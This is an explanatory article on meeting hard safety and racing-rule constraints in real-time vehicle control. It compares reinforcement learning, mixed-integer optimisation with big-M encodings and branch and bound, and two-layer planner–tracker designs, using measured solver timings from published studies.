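# Hard safety constraints in real-time vehicle control: reinforcement learning, mixed-integer optimisation and two-layer designs

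## What a vehicle controller must do, and how fast

A vehicle controller is software that repeatedly turns measurements of a car and its surroundings into steering, throttle and brake commands while the car is moving. Some limits on those commands come from physics and geometry, such as tyre grip and the edge of the road. Others come from rules, such as the racing rule that a driver may change lanes only a fixed number of times along one straight. A very slow car can meet all these limits fairly easily, but meeting them is harder when the car must also be quick. Much of the research therefore comes from autonomous racing, where an overly cautious car loses.

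### One turn of the control loop

A vehicle controller repeatedly observes, decides and issues commands. Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge*, for the full-size single-seater with which their Munich team won the first Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League in April 2024. The software merges data from laser scanners, radar, satellite positioning and motion sensors into one estimate of the car's position and speed, and it tracks other cars up to 200 m away. A planner computes a target trajectory and an emergency trajectory, then a tracking controller and several lower-level controllers convert the trajectory into actuator signals. *From Zero to High-Speed Racing* (2025) describes software for an Indy Autonomous Challenge car that divides the decision between two modules. One chooses whether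 to keep a distance from the car ahead or overtake it, and the other generates a path the car can physically drive. A control module then issues steering, throttle, brake and gear commands.

The control period is the time between two commands. The vehicle follows each command until the next one, whatever happens on the track in between. Thakkar, Samyal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Control for Multi-Agent Autonomous Racing*, raced simulated karts with a period of 20 ms, or 50 commands a second (50 Hz), the fastest rate their simulator allows. In 20 ms, a kart at its top speed of 15 m/s travels 0.3 m, and a car at 30 m/s, about motorway speed, travels 0.6 m. At 25 Hz the period is 40 ms and these distances double.

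Reaction time determines how soon a car responds to a surprise. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) gives 277 ms as the delay from sensing to action in a student team's driverless race car, compared with typical human reaction times at the wheel of 600 to 700 ms. At 30 m/s, a car travels about 8 m in 277 ms and about 20 m in a typical human reaction time. The control period is a separate quantity that determines how long a small error can grow before the next correction. A car at 30 m/s whose heading is one degree off drifts sideways by about a centimetre in 20 ms and by half a metre in a second.

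Delay matters even when the controller keeps sending commands, because traffic keeps moving while it computes. In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a road-driving system that is meant to make a decision every 100 ms in simulation but overruns by about 10 ms. They count the overrun as a control delay, and they tested the system with deliberately delayed commands.

Everything that has to happen within one period competes for the same few milliseconds. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of graduate lecture notes, writes the budget for a simple controller as

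T_est + T_solve + T_comm < h − T_margin

where h is the control period, T_est the time needed to estimate the car's state, T_solve the time needed to compute the command, T_comm the time needed to send it, and T_margin a reserve. Suppose that at 50 Hz estimation takes 5 ms, communication 2 ms and the reserve 3 ms. The decision itself then gets 10 ms. Lee adds that the average solving time is not enough to judge by, and this matters a great deal for the choice of method. A solver that averages 8 ms but now and then needs 60 ms fits the budget on paper. On the bad occasions it returns a command for a place that a car at 30 m/s left 1.8 m ago, and the bad occasions tend to be the difficult ones, with several limits close at once.

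### What the commands must respect

A hard constraint must hold at every moment, even if performance suffers. A controller may violate a soft constraint, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. Not hitting a wall is naturally a hard constraint, and staying near the ideal racing line is naturally a soft one. An optimiser can soften a constraint by adding a slack variable, s. If the hard constraint is g ≤ 0, where g measures how far the car exceeds some limit, the soft version is g ≤ s with s ≥ 0, and the penalty grows with s.

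Making every constraint hard is risky because the constraints may then have no solution. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes this as a well-known limitation that leaves the controller with no command to give, so an auxiliary controller must step in. Soft constraints remove that problem because a large enough s always satisfies them, but they no longer forbid anything. Lee advises keeping physical actuator limits hard and warns that softening a collision constraint changes what counts as a feasible solution, since a plan that passes through another car becomes admissible with a large enough penalty.

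A controller must also avoid states from which it can no longer satisfy a hard constraint. The karts of Thakkar and colleagues can brake at up to 6 m/s², so stopping from 15 m/s takes 2.5 s and v²/2a = 225/12, or just under 19 m. If a wall stands 15 m ahead and there is no way round it, the kart has not yet broken any rule, but no command can stop it from hitting the wall. Replanning more often does not help, as Lee points out with a similar example of a cart, because it cannot increase the braking force. The controller's horizon, which is how far ahead it plans, must therefore be at least the time it needs to stop, here 125 control periods.

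A second distinction, independent of the first, is whether a limit is continuous, meaning that a small change in steering moves the car only a little closer to it or further from it. The track edge and tyre grip are both continuous limits. Planners usually treat grip as a ceiling on how hard the car may brake, accelerate and corner. Hoffmann and colleagues cite measurements from several tracks in which grip commonly varies by 50% from place to place, so their software divides the track into small cells and stores a grip multiplier for each one. Even with this variation, a planner can compute how much acceleration a trajectory needs and compare it with the ceiling.

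A discrete rule depends on counts, categories or yes/no conditions. The limit on lane changes is discrete, and so is the racing convention that the car behind carries more of the responsibility for avoiding a collision. A car can break such a rule without any gradual warning. If it has used up its lane changes, it may be cruising safely in the middle of its lane, yet the next small drift across a line is a violation. A controller cannot judge whether the drift is legal from position and speed alone, because that depends on what the car did earlier on the same straight. For overtaking, Jardali, Yin and Liu (2026), in *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control*, treat the track edges as a continuous range of allowed positions and the passing side as a yes/no variable. If an optimiser may set that variable to something between yes and no,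 some of its answers match no manoeuvre a car can drive, such as a path halfway between passing on the left and passing on the right, which leads into the back of the other car.

A discrete rule can be soft, and a continuous one can be hard. For example, a designer can penalise breaches of the lane-change limit instead of forbidding them, and can forbid the vehicle from ever crossing the track edge. Most of the difficulty described below comes from rules that are both discrete and hard.

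### Optimisation with a model

One family of methods computes each command by solving an optimisation problem on board. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller uses a mathematical model of the car to predict where a sequence of commands will take it. At every control period, the controller estimates the current state, searches for the lowest-cost sequence that keeps the predicted motion within all the constraints, and applies only the first command. It then repeats the process with the horizon shifted forward by one step. This makes MPC a form of feedback, because each new problem starts from the latest state estimate, which reflects the effects of a gust of wind or a wrong guess about another driver. The constraints appear explicitly in the problem, so software can check a plan against each of them before the car follows it. Lee cautions that this check does not guarantee safety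 between the predicted instants, or when the model or the state estimate is wrong.

If the model and constraints are linear and the cost is quadratic (and bowl-shaped, as designers normally arrange), each problem is a convex quadratic program, which has a single lowest value that solvers find reliably. Discrete choices make the problem non-convex. A problem in which some variables must be whole numbers is a mixed-integer program, and with a quadratic cost and linear constraints it is a mixed-integer quadratic program, or MIQP. The number of combinations grows very fast with the horizon. Three lanes to choose from at each of 10 future steps make 59,049 lane sequences, and 20 steps make about 3.5 billion. Good solvers rule out most of these without examining them one by one, but Quirynen, Safaoui and Di Cairano (2024) acknowledge in *Real-time Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming for Vehicle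 Decision Making and Motion Planning* that the worst case remains combinatorial. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every instance in a time growing only moderately with its size. If the car model or the rules are also nonlinear, the result is a mixed-integer nonlinear program, which is generally harder still.

### Reinforcement learning

The other family does the heavy computation in advance. A policy is a function that maps what the vehicle observes to an action, and in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network. The designer defines a reward, a number that scores each moment of driving, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to choose actions that lead to a high total reward more often. A penalty is a negative reward for breaking a rule. Thakkar and colleagues reward their learned drivers for passing checkpoints and for passing them quickly.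 They penalise swerving too often on a straight, leaving the track or hitting a wall, and colliding, with a larger penalty for the kart at fault. Because untrained policies crash often, training takes place in simulation, where the karts race against copies of themselves.

A penalty is more like a soft constraint than a hard one, because it is added to the same sum as the rewards, and a large enough gain elsewhere in the sum can outweigh it.

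Learned policies are attractive at run time because they are fast. To choose an action, the computer passes the observation once through the network, which takes a fixed amount of arithmetic and involves no search that might overrun. In the kart simulator, the observation is small, consisting of the state of every kart and nine simulated laser distances, and the network returns commands at 50 Hz. This speed advantage applies to compact networks, but recent road-driving models have become larger. Wang and colleagues put the stronger driving models that learn from multi-camera video at 340 to 790 ms per decision. Their own system needs about 110 ms because it runs the large video model on a second processor, which updates its picture of the scene only once a second.

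Lee presents optimal control, the tradition behind MPC, and reinforcement learning as complementary approaches to one problem, with much of their mathematics in common. In practice, they handle rules differently. MPC includes the lane-change limit as an explicit constraint in the optimisation problem. In reinforcement learning, the limit influences training through a penalty, but none of the trained network's numerical weights stands for "at most L lane changes". Engineers call a learned policy a black box because inspecting its weights does not show whether the car will obey the rule, so compliance has to be inferred from behaviour.

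The well-known racing policy of Wurman and colleagues outperformed expert human drivers while keeping to racing etiquette. Thakkar and colleagues report in their follow-up paper on team racing, *Hierarchical Control for Cooperative Teams in Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2022), that its designers did not encode the rules directly. Instead, they had human experts judge how the trained policy drove, and then adjusted the parameters that affect its aggressiveness. This procedure can produce a very good driver, but it gives evidence only about the situations the experts saw, whereas a hard constraint must hold in all situations. Quirynen and colleagues argue more generally that decision-making by machine learning often lacks interpretability and may lack safety guarantees unless the designer adds a separate safety layer.

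### The case for two layers

Neither family, then, offers an obvious way to obey discrete, hard rules fifty times a second. In 2022, Thakkar and colleagues drew a design conclusion from this. Their argument consists of three claims, any one of which could be false even if the other two are true.

1. **Exact optimisation is too slow.** Racing rules involve nonlinear constraints over continuous and discrete variables, and a mixed-integer nonlinear solver is unlikely to run at the 25 to 50 Hz that precise control needs.
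2. **The faster substitutes fall short.** The deadline pushes designers towards a learned policy or towards an optimiser with a short horizon or fewer rules. The resulting driver may break rules, or it may miss moves that pay off only later in the race.
3. **Splitting the work avoids both problems.** A slow upper layer, the tactical planner, makes the discrete choices over a long horizon and hands down waypoints, meaning target positions and speeds. A fast lower layer, the tracker, turns the waypoints into steering and speed commands.

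The first claim is a forecast about solvers, and measurement can settle it for a given computer, set of rules and horizon. It concerns only nonlinear programs solved at control rate, so a fast result for an MIQP with a simplified car model would weaken it but not quite refute it. Jardali and colleagues repeated the concern in July 2026, writing that the computation needed for mixed-integer formulations grows rapidly with the horizon and limits their direct use in real time.

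Because the second claim uses the word "may", a single illegal lane change would make it true. The design conclusion follows only if a single policy breaks rules or plans badly often enough to matter, and if more training or a better reward would not fix the problem. An engineer could accept the first claim in full and still prefer one well-trained network.

Longer time steps let a controller plan over the same horizon with fewer steps. A 10-second horizon has 500 steps of 20 ms but only 10 steps of one second. For road cars, Quirynen and colleagues use a planner with steps of 0.4 to 2 s over a horizon of 10 to 20 s, and a tracker with steps of 0.02 to 0.1 s over 2 to 4 s. The planner can use whole-number variables because it has few steps and a looser deadline. The tracker can use a more accurate model of the car because the planner has already made the discrete decisions.

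The arithmetic does not show that the car as a whole obeys the rules. In the team-racing paper, Thakkar and colleagues state that they assume the tracking commands will follow the rules if the waypoints do. In their races the planner runs at 1 Hz and the tracker at 50 Hz, so a kart at top speed travels 15 m and receives 50 commands between one plan and the next. The assumption has to hold for all 50 commands, including those the tracker issues after another kart does something the planner did not predict.

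## Writing driving rules as constraints

An optimiser can enforce a rule such as "do not weave on the straight" only if the rule is written as inequalities on quantities that it can compute from the cars' positions and speeds. Thakkar, Samyal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Control for Head-to-Head Autonomous Racing*, wrote two rules of motor racing in this way for a game between two karts.

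### Two racing rules as formulas

The gap rule sets how close the karts may come. Let d be the distance from the nose of kart i to kart j. At every time step,

d ≥ s1 if kart i is behind kart j, and d ≥ s0 otherwise,

where s1 is larger than s0. Karts may race close together side by side, but a following kart must leave enough room to avoid a rear-end collision. Since only the follower owes the larger gap, the leader can choose its path without guarding against a reckless move from behind.

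The lane-change limit applies on straights. Drivers may change lanes freely in a curve, but at most L times along one straight, because a leader who zigzags leaves the kart behind no safe way to attempt a pass. Since legality depends on earlier changes, the formulation carries a count ℓ from one step to the next:

- ℓ_t = ℓ_{t−1} + 1 if the kart has changed lane since the previous step and both steps lie on the same kind of section (straight or curve);
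- ℓ_t = 0 otherwise.

On a straight, ℓ_t must not exceed L. The printed recursion has a slip, however. "Otherwise" includes every step on which the kart simply stays in its lane, so the count falls back to zero one step after each change. At 50 Hz it could reach 2 only if the kart crossed lane lines in two successive periods of 20 ms. The accompanying text describes a running count for the whole straight, which needs a third case: ℓ_t = ℓ_{t−1} if the kart stays in its lane on the same section. The 2024 journal version of the team-racing paper by Thakkar and colleagues has the same omission. A short drive shows the difference:

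| Step | Section | Lane | Running count | Count as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | straight | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | straight | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | straight | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | straight | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | curve | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If L = 1, the kart breaks the rule at step 4, but the printed formula misses the violation.

### Why gradients do not help

Many fast optimisers rely on gradients. They compute how the cost and each constraint would change if each command changed slightly, then adjust the commands to reduce the cost and meet the constraints. This works well for continuous limits. If a planned path runs 10 cm outside the track edge, the gradient indicates which way to steer and roughly how far.

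The lane-change count offers no such guidance. Suppose a planned path strays 40 cm over a lane line and so makes one lane change too many. Shifting the path back by 1 cm or 10 cm does not change the count, so the slope is zero. At 40 cm the count drops by one, and the slope at that point is undefined.

Under the gap rule, the distance between the karts does vary smoothly, but the required distance jumps. If s0 were 1 m and s1 were 4 m, a kart 2 m from its rival would be legal while alongside and 2 m too close as soon as it counted as behind. An optimiser can't detect that jump in advance from the gradient. Thakkar and colleagues write that such rules "cannot be easily differentiated", and they expect most state-of-the-art optimisation algorithms to be inapplicable or to struggle in real time.

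A designer could replace each jump with a steep ramp, which does have a slope. When Prignoli, Borrelli and colleagues (2025) encoded a right-of-way rule for overtaking in *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing*, they kept the jump and represented it with yes/no variables, because the approximation error from a ramp may spoil the formulation. In the example above, a kart halfway up the ramp would have to keep a gap of 2.5 m, a distance that appears nowhere in the rule.

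### Switching an inequality on and off

A binary variable is a whole-number variable that can only be 0 or 1. The big-M technique uses one to switch an inequality on or off. Suppose that at some step of a plan another car will be 60 m from the planning car's present position, and that a follower must stay 20 m back. If the planning car decides to follow, its position p at that step can be at most 40 m. If it decides to overtake, this limit must disappear. Let b = 1 mean "follow" and write

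p ≤ 40 + M(1 − b).

With b = 1 the inequality becomes p ≤ 40. With b = 0 it becomes p ≤ 40 + M, which has no effect if M is large enough. A car limited to 20 m/s travels at most 300 m in a 15-second plan, so M = 260 is enough. The solver now has a linear inequality and a binary variable in place of an if-statement. *Distributed Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming for Mixed-Traffic Intersection Control* (2025) applies the same technique to "or" statements, for example to stop two connected vehicles from occupying conflicting parts of an intersection at the same time.

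If M is too small, it rules out legal manoeuvres. With M = 100, for example, an overtaking car could get no further than 140 m. If M is too large, rounding can make the constraint fail, because solvers accept binary variables that are only very nearly 0 or 1. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, part of the manual for a widely used commercial solver, gives a default tolerance of 10⁻⁵. In its example, the constraint x ≤ 10⁶y should force x to be 0 when y is 0, but x can reach almost 10 while y still counts as 0. Replacing 10⁶ with 10³ reduces this error to 0.01.

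For the car, M = 10⁶ and b = 0.99999 would move the limit from 40 m to 50 m. The solver's output would show the car following at the proper distance even though half of the 20 m margin was gone. With M = 260, the error is under 3 mm. Gurobi also accepts indicator constraints, which express the implication directly and need no M. They can be more accurate but often take longer to solve.

### A complete encoding for road driving

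Quirynen and colleagues built their road planner largely from pieces of this kind. In their simulations it plans 15 steps of one second each.

**Lane changes.** Each step has one binary variable for "change left" and one for "change right", and at most one of them can be 1. A change moves the target lane centre sideways by one lane width. A separate constraint keeps the car within half a lane width of that centre, so the planned path cannot cross into another lane unless one of the two variables is 1. The counter is then a simple sum:

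n(i+1) = n(i) + left(i) + right(i), with 0 ≤ n(i) ≤ n_max.

Adding whole numbers always gives a whole number, so n does not need to be an integer variable. The limit adds one continuous variable and one bound per step. In 2022, Thakkar and colleagues gave this rule as an example of one that is easy to state in words but challenging to encode for existing real-time methods, and they repeated the remark in the journal version of the team paper in February 2024. By September 2024, a road planner included the rule as a bounded counter. Since the rule can be encoded, their objection now has to rest on other parts of the racing problem, which are nonlinear motion, a rival who also makes choices, and the time available to solve it all.

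The road counter does not quite enforce the racing rule, though, because it restarts at zero each time the planner solves the problem. If n_max is 2 and the planner runs every second, a car that has just used both its changes can make two more a second later. The bound limits weaving within one plan but not along a whole straight. To enforce the racing rule, a designer could start n at the number of changes the car has already made on the current straight and use the zone variables described below to reset it where the straight ends.

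A timer enforces a minimum delay, t_min, between lane changes. It increases by one step length whenever the car keeps its lane and resets to zero when the car changes lanes. The planner may set either lane-change variable to 1 only if the timer has reached t_min. With one-second steps and t_min = 3 s, a change at step 2 rules out another at steps 3, 4 and 5. The reset and the t_min condition are both if-statements, which big-M inequalities can express.

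**Other vehicles.** A rectangle around each vehicle marks the area the planning car must avoid. Since a path halfway between passing left and passing right leads into the vehicle, Quirynen and colleagues divide the space outside the rectangle into four regions: behind the vehicle, ahead of it, to its right and to its left. Each region has a binary variable, and the four variables must add up to 1, so the car must be in exactly one region at every step.

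This also reproduces most of the gap rule. In the "behind" region, the car must keep a distance that grows with its speed, and the recommended distance is about two seconds of travel, or 40 m at 20 m/s. In the side regions it needs only sideways clearance. The choice of region therefore replaces the indicator for "behind". The road planner requires the same two-second margin when the car is ahead, but the racing rule requires less of the leader, so a racing version would need a smaller margin there.

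Slack variables let the car enter the outer part of the rectangle with a large penalty, and an upper limit on the slack makes the inner part a hard constraint. If the margin is 40 m and the slack can be at most 25 m, the last 15 m are always forbidden. The same rectangles can represent traffic lights, by making an intersection an obstacle at the steps of the plan when the light will be red.

**Zones.** Some rules depend on where the car is. The planner divides the road ahead into stretches and gives each a binary variable that equals 1 only while the car is in that stretch. A limit of 50 km/h followed by one of 30 km/h becomes

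v ≤ 50·b₁ + 30·b₂,

and since exactly one of the two variables is 1, the correct limit always applies. A similar pair of inequalities sets the range of available lanes, so where a road narrows from three lanes to two, the car must leave the closing lane in time. Zones can also ban lane changes. Quirynen and colleagues tried this with small robot cars on a figure-of-eight track where the rule allowed changes only in one loop. During a 200-second run, the car changed lanes only there, and at one point it queued behind a slower vehicle because overtaking was not allowed.

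Such permissions can also be soft. *Integrated Eco-Driving and Powertrain Optimization for Hybrid Vehicles in Complex Urban Traffic* (2026) uses separate lane-change variables for each lane and adds slack variables that allow a plan to make lane changes the road markings forbid. In an emergency, another constraint forces a lane change.

### The size of the problem

Quirynen and colleagues count the binary variables per step as

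2 + 3 × (number of obstacles) + (number of zones).

The 2 in the formula counts the lane-change variables. Each obstacle has four regions but needs only three variables, because the fourth must be 1 when the other three are 0, and 0 otherwise. Three obstacles and three zones therefore require 2 + 9 + 3 = 14 binary variables per step, or 210 over 15 steps. The eight test scenarios use 10 to 18 per step, or 150 to 270 per plan.

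The 210 binary variables have 2²¹⁰ (about 10⁶³) combinations, but the "exactly one" conditions rule out most of them. Each step has three lane decisions, four regions for each of three obstacles and three zones, which gives 3 × 4³ × 3 = 576 possibilities, or about 10⁴¹ over 15 steps. Whether the encoding is usable in a moving car depends on how fast a solver can search them.

### What the encoding leaves out

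Quirynen and colleagues use a very simple model of the car to keep every constraint linear. The car's position along the road changes with its speed, its speed changes with its acceleration, and the planner chooses the sideways speed directly. One inequality ties the sideways speed to the forward speed, so that a stationary car cannot slide into the next lane. The model has no tyre-grip limit, and it omits limits on sideways acceleration for simplicity. They argue that everyday driving rarely brings out the nonlinear behaviour of tyres, and that a more accurate tracker corrects the remaining error. This argument is weaker for racing, where cars corner close to the limit of grip.

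The planner also checks its constraints only at the one-second steps. At 20 m/s, a car moves 20 m between checks, so a plan could in principle pass through a slower car in the same lane undetected. Quirynen and colleagues show that a safety margin of more than half a step, here 0.5 s, at both ends of the other car prevents this. The two seconds they recommend is well above that minimum.

A larger simplification is that the planner assumes every other driver will continue along the road at constant speed, whatever the planning car does. It corrects wrong predictions by planning again. The racing game uses no fixed prediction. Each driver tries to maximise their lead over the other at the finish while obeying the rules, and the best plan for one depends on what the other chooses. A solution is therefore an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither driver gains by changing only their own.

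Prignoli and colleagues combined the two approaches by putting big-M rules inside a two-player game. An attacking car gains the right of way when it is within two car lengths of the defender and at least half a car width to one side. The defender must then leave one and a half car widths on that side, if that much room existed when the attacker gained the right. Like the lane-change limit, this rule depends on the past, so the optimiser must store both cars' positions from when the attacker gained the right. The planner solves each driver's problem in turn, holding the other's plan fixed, until the plans stop changing or a set number of rounds has passed. In 100 simulated attempts, the attacker completed 96% of its overtakes when it accounted for the defender's obligation, and 29% when it planned against a fixed prediction. The horizon was only one second, and Prignoli and colleagues left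 the computing load for later work.

A middle course is to predict other drivers with a formula that includes their reactions. Without one, a planner trying to merge into dense traffic may wait forever for a gap that would open if it began to move over. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each nearby driver is either cautious and will yield, or aggressive and will close the gap. The driver's type is unknown, so the planner optimises over a branching set of possible responses. It uses the same lane-change variables and four regions as the road planner. With up to five other vehicles, the problem has 819 integer variables for a plan covering only 1.6 s. Solving the full problem on a laptop processor took between about 0.4 and 3 s, longer than the planner's 0.2 s time step.

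## Checking whether a mixed-integer optimiser meets the deadline

The road planner of Quirynen and colleagues has to pick one of about 10⁴¹ legal combinations of yes/no values for each plan. The standard method, branch and bound, solves a series of easier problems and uses each answer to rule out whole groups of combinations. How many it can rule out depends on the traffic, so the solving time varies between plans, and a control loop has to allow for the longest solving time.

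### Branch and bound with two yes/no choices

Suppose a planner's target is to have the car 100 m further along the road at the end of a short plan. A van is ahead but will soon turn off, and beyond the turning there is a slow lorry. If the car stays behind both, it covers 40 m. Passing the van (a = 1) gains 30 m and passing the lorry (b = 1) gains another 30 m, so the car covers p = 40 + 30a + 30b metres. The planner charges 4 points for passing the van, 12 for passing the lorry, and a penalty for falling short of 100 m:

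cost = ((100 − p)/10)² + 4a + 12b.

The solver first relaxes the problem by letting a and b take any value between 0 and 1. This leaves an ordinary quadratic program, whose lowest cost is 12, at a = 1 and b = 1/3. The car cannot carry out a third of an overtaking manoeuvre, so this solution is not a real plan. But dropping a requirement cannot raise the lowest cost, so 12 is a lower bound on the cost of every real plan.

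Next the solver branches on b, the variable that came out fractional, by solving one relaxed problem with b = 0 and another with b = 1. With b = 0, the best value of a is 1 and the cost is 13. Both variables are now whole, so this is a real plan (pass the van, stay behind the lorry), and the solver stores it. With b = 1, the best value of a is 7/9 and the cost is about 15.6, so every real plan that passes the lorry costs at least that much, which is worse than the stored plan. The solver prunes this branch, discarding both of its combinations without examining either. No branches remain, so 13 is the lowest possible cost.

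The search required solving three relaxed problems, and trying every combination would have required four. With more variables, the saving can be much larger, or there can be none. If the solver can prune nothing until every variable has a value, it must solve 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 relaxed problems for n binary variables. At 0.1 ms each, 10 variables would take 0.2 s, 20 variables 3.5 minutes, and 30 variables 2.5 days.

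Pruning fails when the relaxed costs are too low, and big-M constraints tend to make them so. In the earlier example of a car that must either follow or overtake, the limit was p ≤ 40 + 260(1 − b). A relaxed problem can set b to 0.5, which moves the limit from 40 m to 170 m and lets the car drive through the one in front. The relaxed cost is then a poor estimate of what a real plan would cost. An unnecessarily large M makes the estimate worse.

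Solvers therefore try to simplify the problem before they branch. BB-ASIPM, which Quirynen and colleagues developed for control problems, first works out what the constraints imply. For instance, if a car cannot reach a zone within the first five steps, the five binary variables for that zone must be 0. The solver also temporarily sets a variable to 0 and then to 1 to see what else follows, and it reuses the search from the previous plan, because successive plans are usually similar. With 150 to 270 binary variables per plan, it needed only 4 to 8 branch-and-bound iterations on average in the eight test scenarios, and 65 for the hardest plan.

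### Measured solving times

The eight scenarios simulate everyday road driving, such as overtaking three vehicles, merging where a lane ends and turning left across oncoming traffic. Quirynen and colleagues compared BB-ASIPM with two commercial solvers, Gurobi and MOSEK, on one core of a 2.4 GHz Intel Core i9 processor. They then ran BB-ASIPM on two dSPACE units, which the car industry uses to test control software. The Scalexio has a 2.8 GHz Intel i7 processor, and the MicroAutoBox-III has a much slower ARM processor. Each range below gives the lowest and highest values across the eight scenarios.

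| Solver | Computer | Average solve | Slowest solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | Core i9 | 5–13 ms | 19–32 ms |
| MOSEK | Core i9 | 32–143 ms | 154–559 ms |
| BB-ASIPM | Core i9 | 6–22 ms | 46–85 ms |
| BB-ASIPM | Scalexio | 13–28 ms | 56–185 ms |
| BB-ASIPM | MicroAutoBox-III | 55–120 ms | 240–774 ms |

All of Gurobi's solves fit within the 40 ms period of a 25 Hz loop. At 50 Hz the period is 20 ms, and Gurobi's average solve fits in every scenario, but its slowest fits in only one. If the rest of the loop needs 10 ms, as in the earlier budget, 30 ms remain at 25 Hz, and Gurobi's slowest solve, at 31.5 ms, is 1.5 ms too long. BB-ASIPM exceeded 40 ms at least once in every scenario, even on the Core i9. On the MicroAutoBox-III, its average solve was also too long.

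Average solve times would hide most of this. On the two dSPACE units, the slowest solve took roughly three to eight times as long as the average for the same scenario, and the gap was widest in the scenario with three vehicles to overtake. Such a scene probably offers several manoeuvres with similar objective values, so the bounds separate them only late in the search. On the Scalexio, 99% of all solves finished within 100 ms. With the same spread of times, a 50 Hz loop would have a solve longer than that every two seconds on average. During the slowest solve, which took 185 ms, a car at 30 m/s would travel 5.6 m on an old command.

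Gurobi is the fastest solver in the table but the least suitable for a car. It is closed-source, takes up several megabytes and allocates memory while it runs, which makes its timing hard to guarantee. BB-ASIPM is about 200 KB of self-contained C code, and the planner fixes its memory use in advance, at 16 to 18 MB in total. The Gurobi figures show how fast the problem can be solved on a good desktop processor, and the dSPACE figures are closer to what could be achieved in a production car.

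None of this was a problem for the road planner, because it does not run at control rate. In simulation it makes a new plan every second, so even a solve time of 774 ms is fast enough. On the small robot cars it planned every 0.3 s, with a 4.5-second horizon, and a desktop computer always finished within 120 ms. A lower-layer tracker with a more accurate car model sent commands at 40 Hz. So the best-documented evidence that mixed-integer planning works in real time comes from the upper layer of a two-layer controller, and it applies only at the planner's slower rate.

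The coarse time steps matter as much as the slow pace, because a 15-second plan that has 210 binary variables with one-second steps would have 10,500 with 20 ms steps. Quirynen and colleagues also varied the number of other vehicles from one to seven, with 200 randomised overtaking runs for each. Gurobi and BB-ASIPM always took less than one second, but MOSEK sometimes took longer. The researchers note that considering five surrounding vehicles is often enough.

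A program with very few binary variables can run much faster. The overtaking planner of Jardali and colleagues uses one binary variable per opponent for the whole horizon, to choose the passing side. With three opponents there are only eight combinations, so a solver could try them all. On an Intel i7-12700H, the planner took 5.5 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 ms. The tracker added 1.6 ms and a small learned component 0.8 ms, so on average all three fit within 20 ms. Jardali and colleagues do not report the slowest time, so these figures do not show whether the planner would meet every 20 ms deadline, though it runs less often than the tracker.

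### Stopping early, with a backup

A controller can also force the solver to stop. Quirynen and colleagues cap the number of branch-and-bound iterations, which limits the solving time. Stopping early often makes the solution only slightly worse. Quirynen and Di Cairano (2021) point out in *Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm for Real-Time Mixed-Integer Nonlinear MPC* that branch and bound may spend most of its time proving that a solution it has already found is the best one.

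In the example of the van and the lorry, the solver has the winning plan, with a cost of 13, after solving two relaxed problems. If it had to stop there, it could return that plan along with the bound of 12, which guarantees that the plan is at most one point, or about 8%, worse than the best.

The danger is that the solver reaches the cap before finding any whole-number plan. Quirynen and colleagues advise a simple backup, such as continuing with the previous plan, staying in lane behind the vehicle ahead, or braking to a stop. All of these carry some risk. The previous plan relies on older predictions of how others will move, and braking to a stop on a racing straight could cause a collision from behind. In their simulations and robot-car runs, BB-ASIPM always found a feasible plan before the cap, and usually the best one. These results are good evidence for ordinary traffic, but they do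 not bound the time the solver needs in untested scenes.

### Nonlinear vehicle models

All the timings so far are for linear car models, but Thakkar and colleagues made their forecast about nonlinear programs, which can be much harder to solve. For example, in *Learning-Based MPC for Fuel Efficient Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mallick, Battocletti and colleagues (2025) optimise the engine torque, the braking force and the choice of one of six gears at each of 15 one-second steps. The program is nonlinear because air drag grows with the square of the speed and fuel use depends on engine speed multiplied by torque.

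Each command was due within one second. With 15 steps, the exact approach took 0.63 s per solve on average in a typical simulated drive, but the slowest solve in 100 drives took 662 s (11 minutes). With 20 steps, the average in a typical drive rose to 1.1 s and the slowest solve took more than 35 minutes. Mallick and colleagues also approximated the nonlinear terms so that Gurobi could solve the problem as an MIQP. The slowest solve then took 32 s with 15 steps and 26 minutes with 20.

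Quirynen and Di Cairano's algorithm is faster but does not guarantee finding the best plan. It starts from a guess, replaces the nonlinear car model with a linear approximation around that guess, and solves the resulting MIQP, whose solution becomes the next guess. After a set number of rounds it freezes the binary variables, so that only quadratic programs remain. One version also limits how far the plan may move in each round, which helps the solver fix many binary variables before it branches. On a simulated vehicle-control problem, the slowest solve took less than 30 ms.

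This would fit a 25 Hz loop with little time to spare, but it would miss the deadline at 50 Hz. The algorithm may also fix the binary variables to a suboptimal manoeuvre, and it can then only improve the path within that manoeuvre. If the fixed choice has no feasible path under the true nonlinear model, the algorithm has to go back and exclude that choice, a step that Quirynen and Di Cairano leave out of their paper.

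### Letting a network choose the binary variables

Nearly all the variation in solving time comes from the search over binary variables. If the car model is linear, fixing these variables leaves only a quadratic program, which takes a few milliseconds to solve. Several groups therefore do the search offline, solving many thousands of sample problems exactly and training a neural network on the solutions to predict the binary variables from the traffic situation. While driving, the car runs the network and solves only the quadratic program. One pass through the network takes nearly the same time in every scene, so very long solving times become rare.

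If a network predicts "left of the van" at one step and "right of the van" at the next, no car can follow the plan, and the quadratic program has no solution. In *A Hybrid Learning-to-Optimize Framework for Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming*, Le, Xie and Mangharam (2025) measured how often a network's predictions fail for a robot steering around three fixed obstacles. Each plan has 20 steps and 240 binary variables. Gurobi took 69.5 ms on average, while the network and quadratic program together took 7.6 ms, about a ninth as long.

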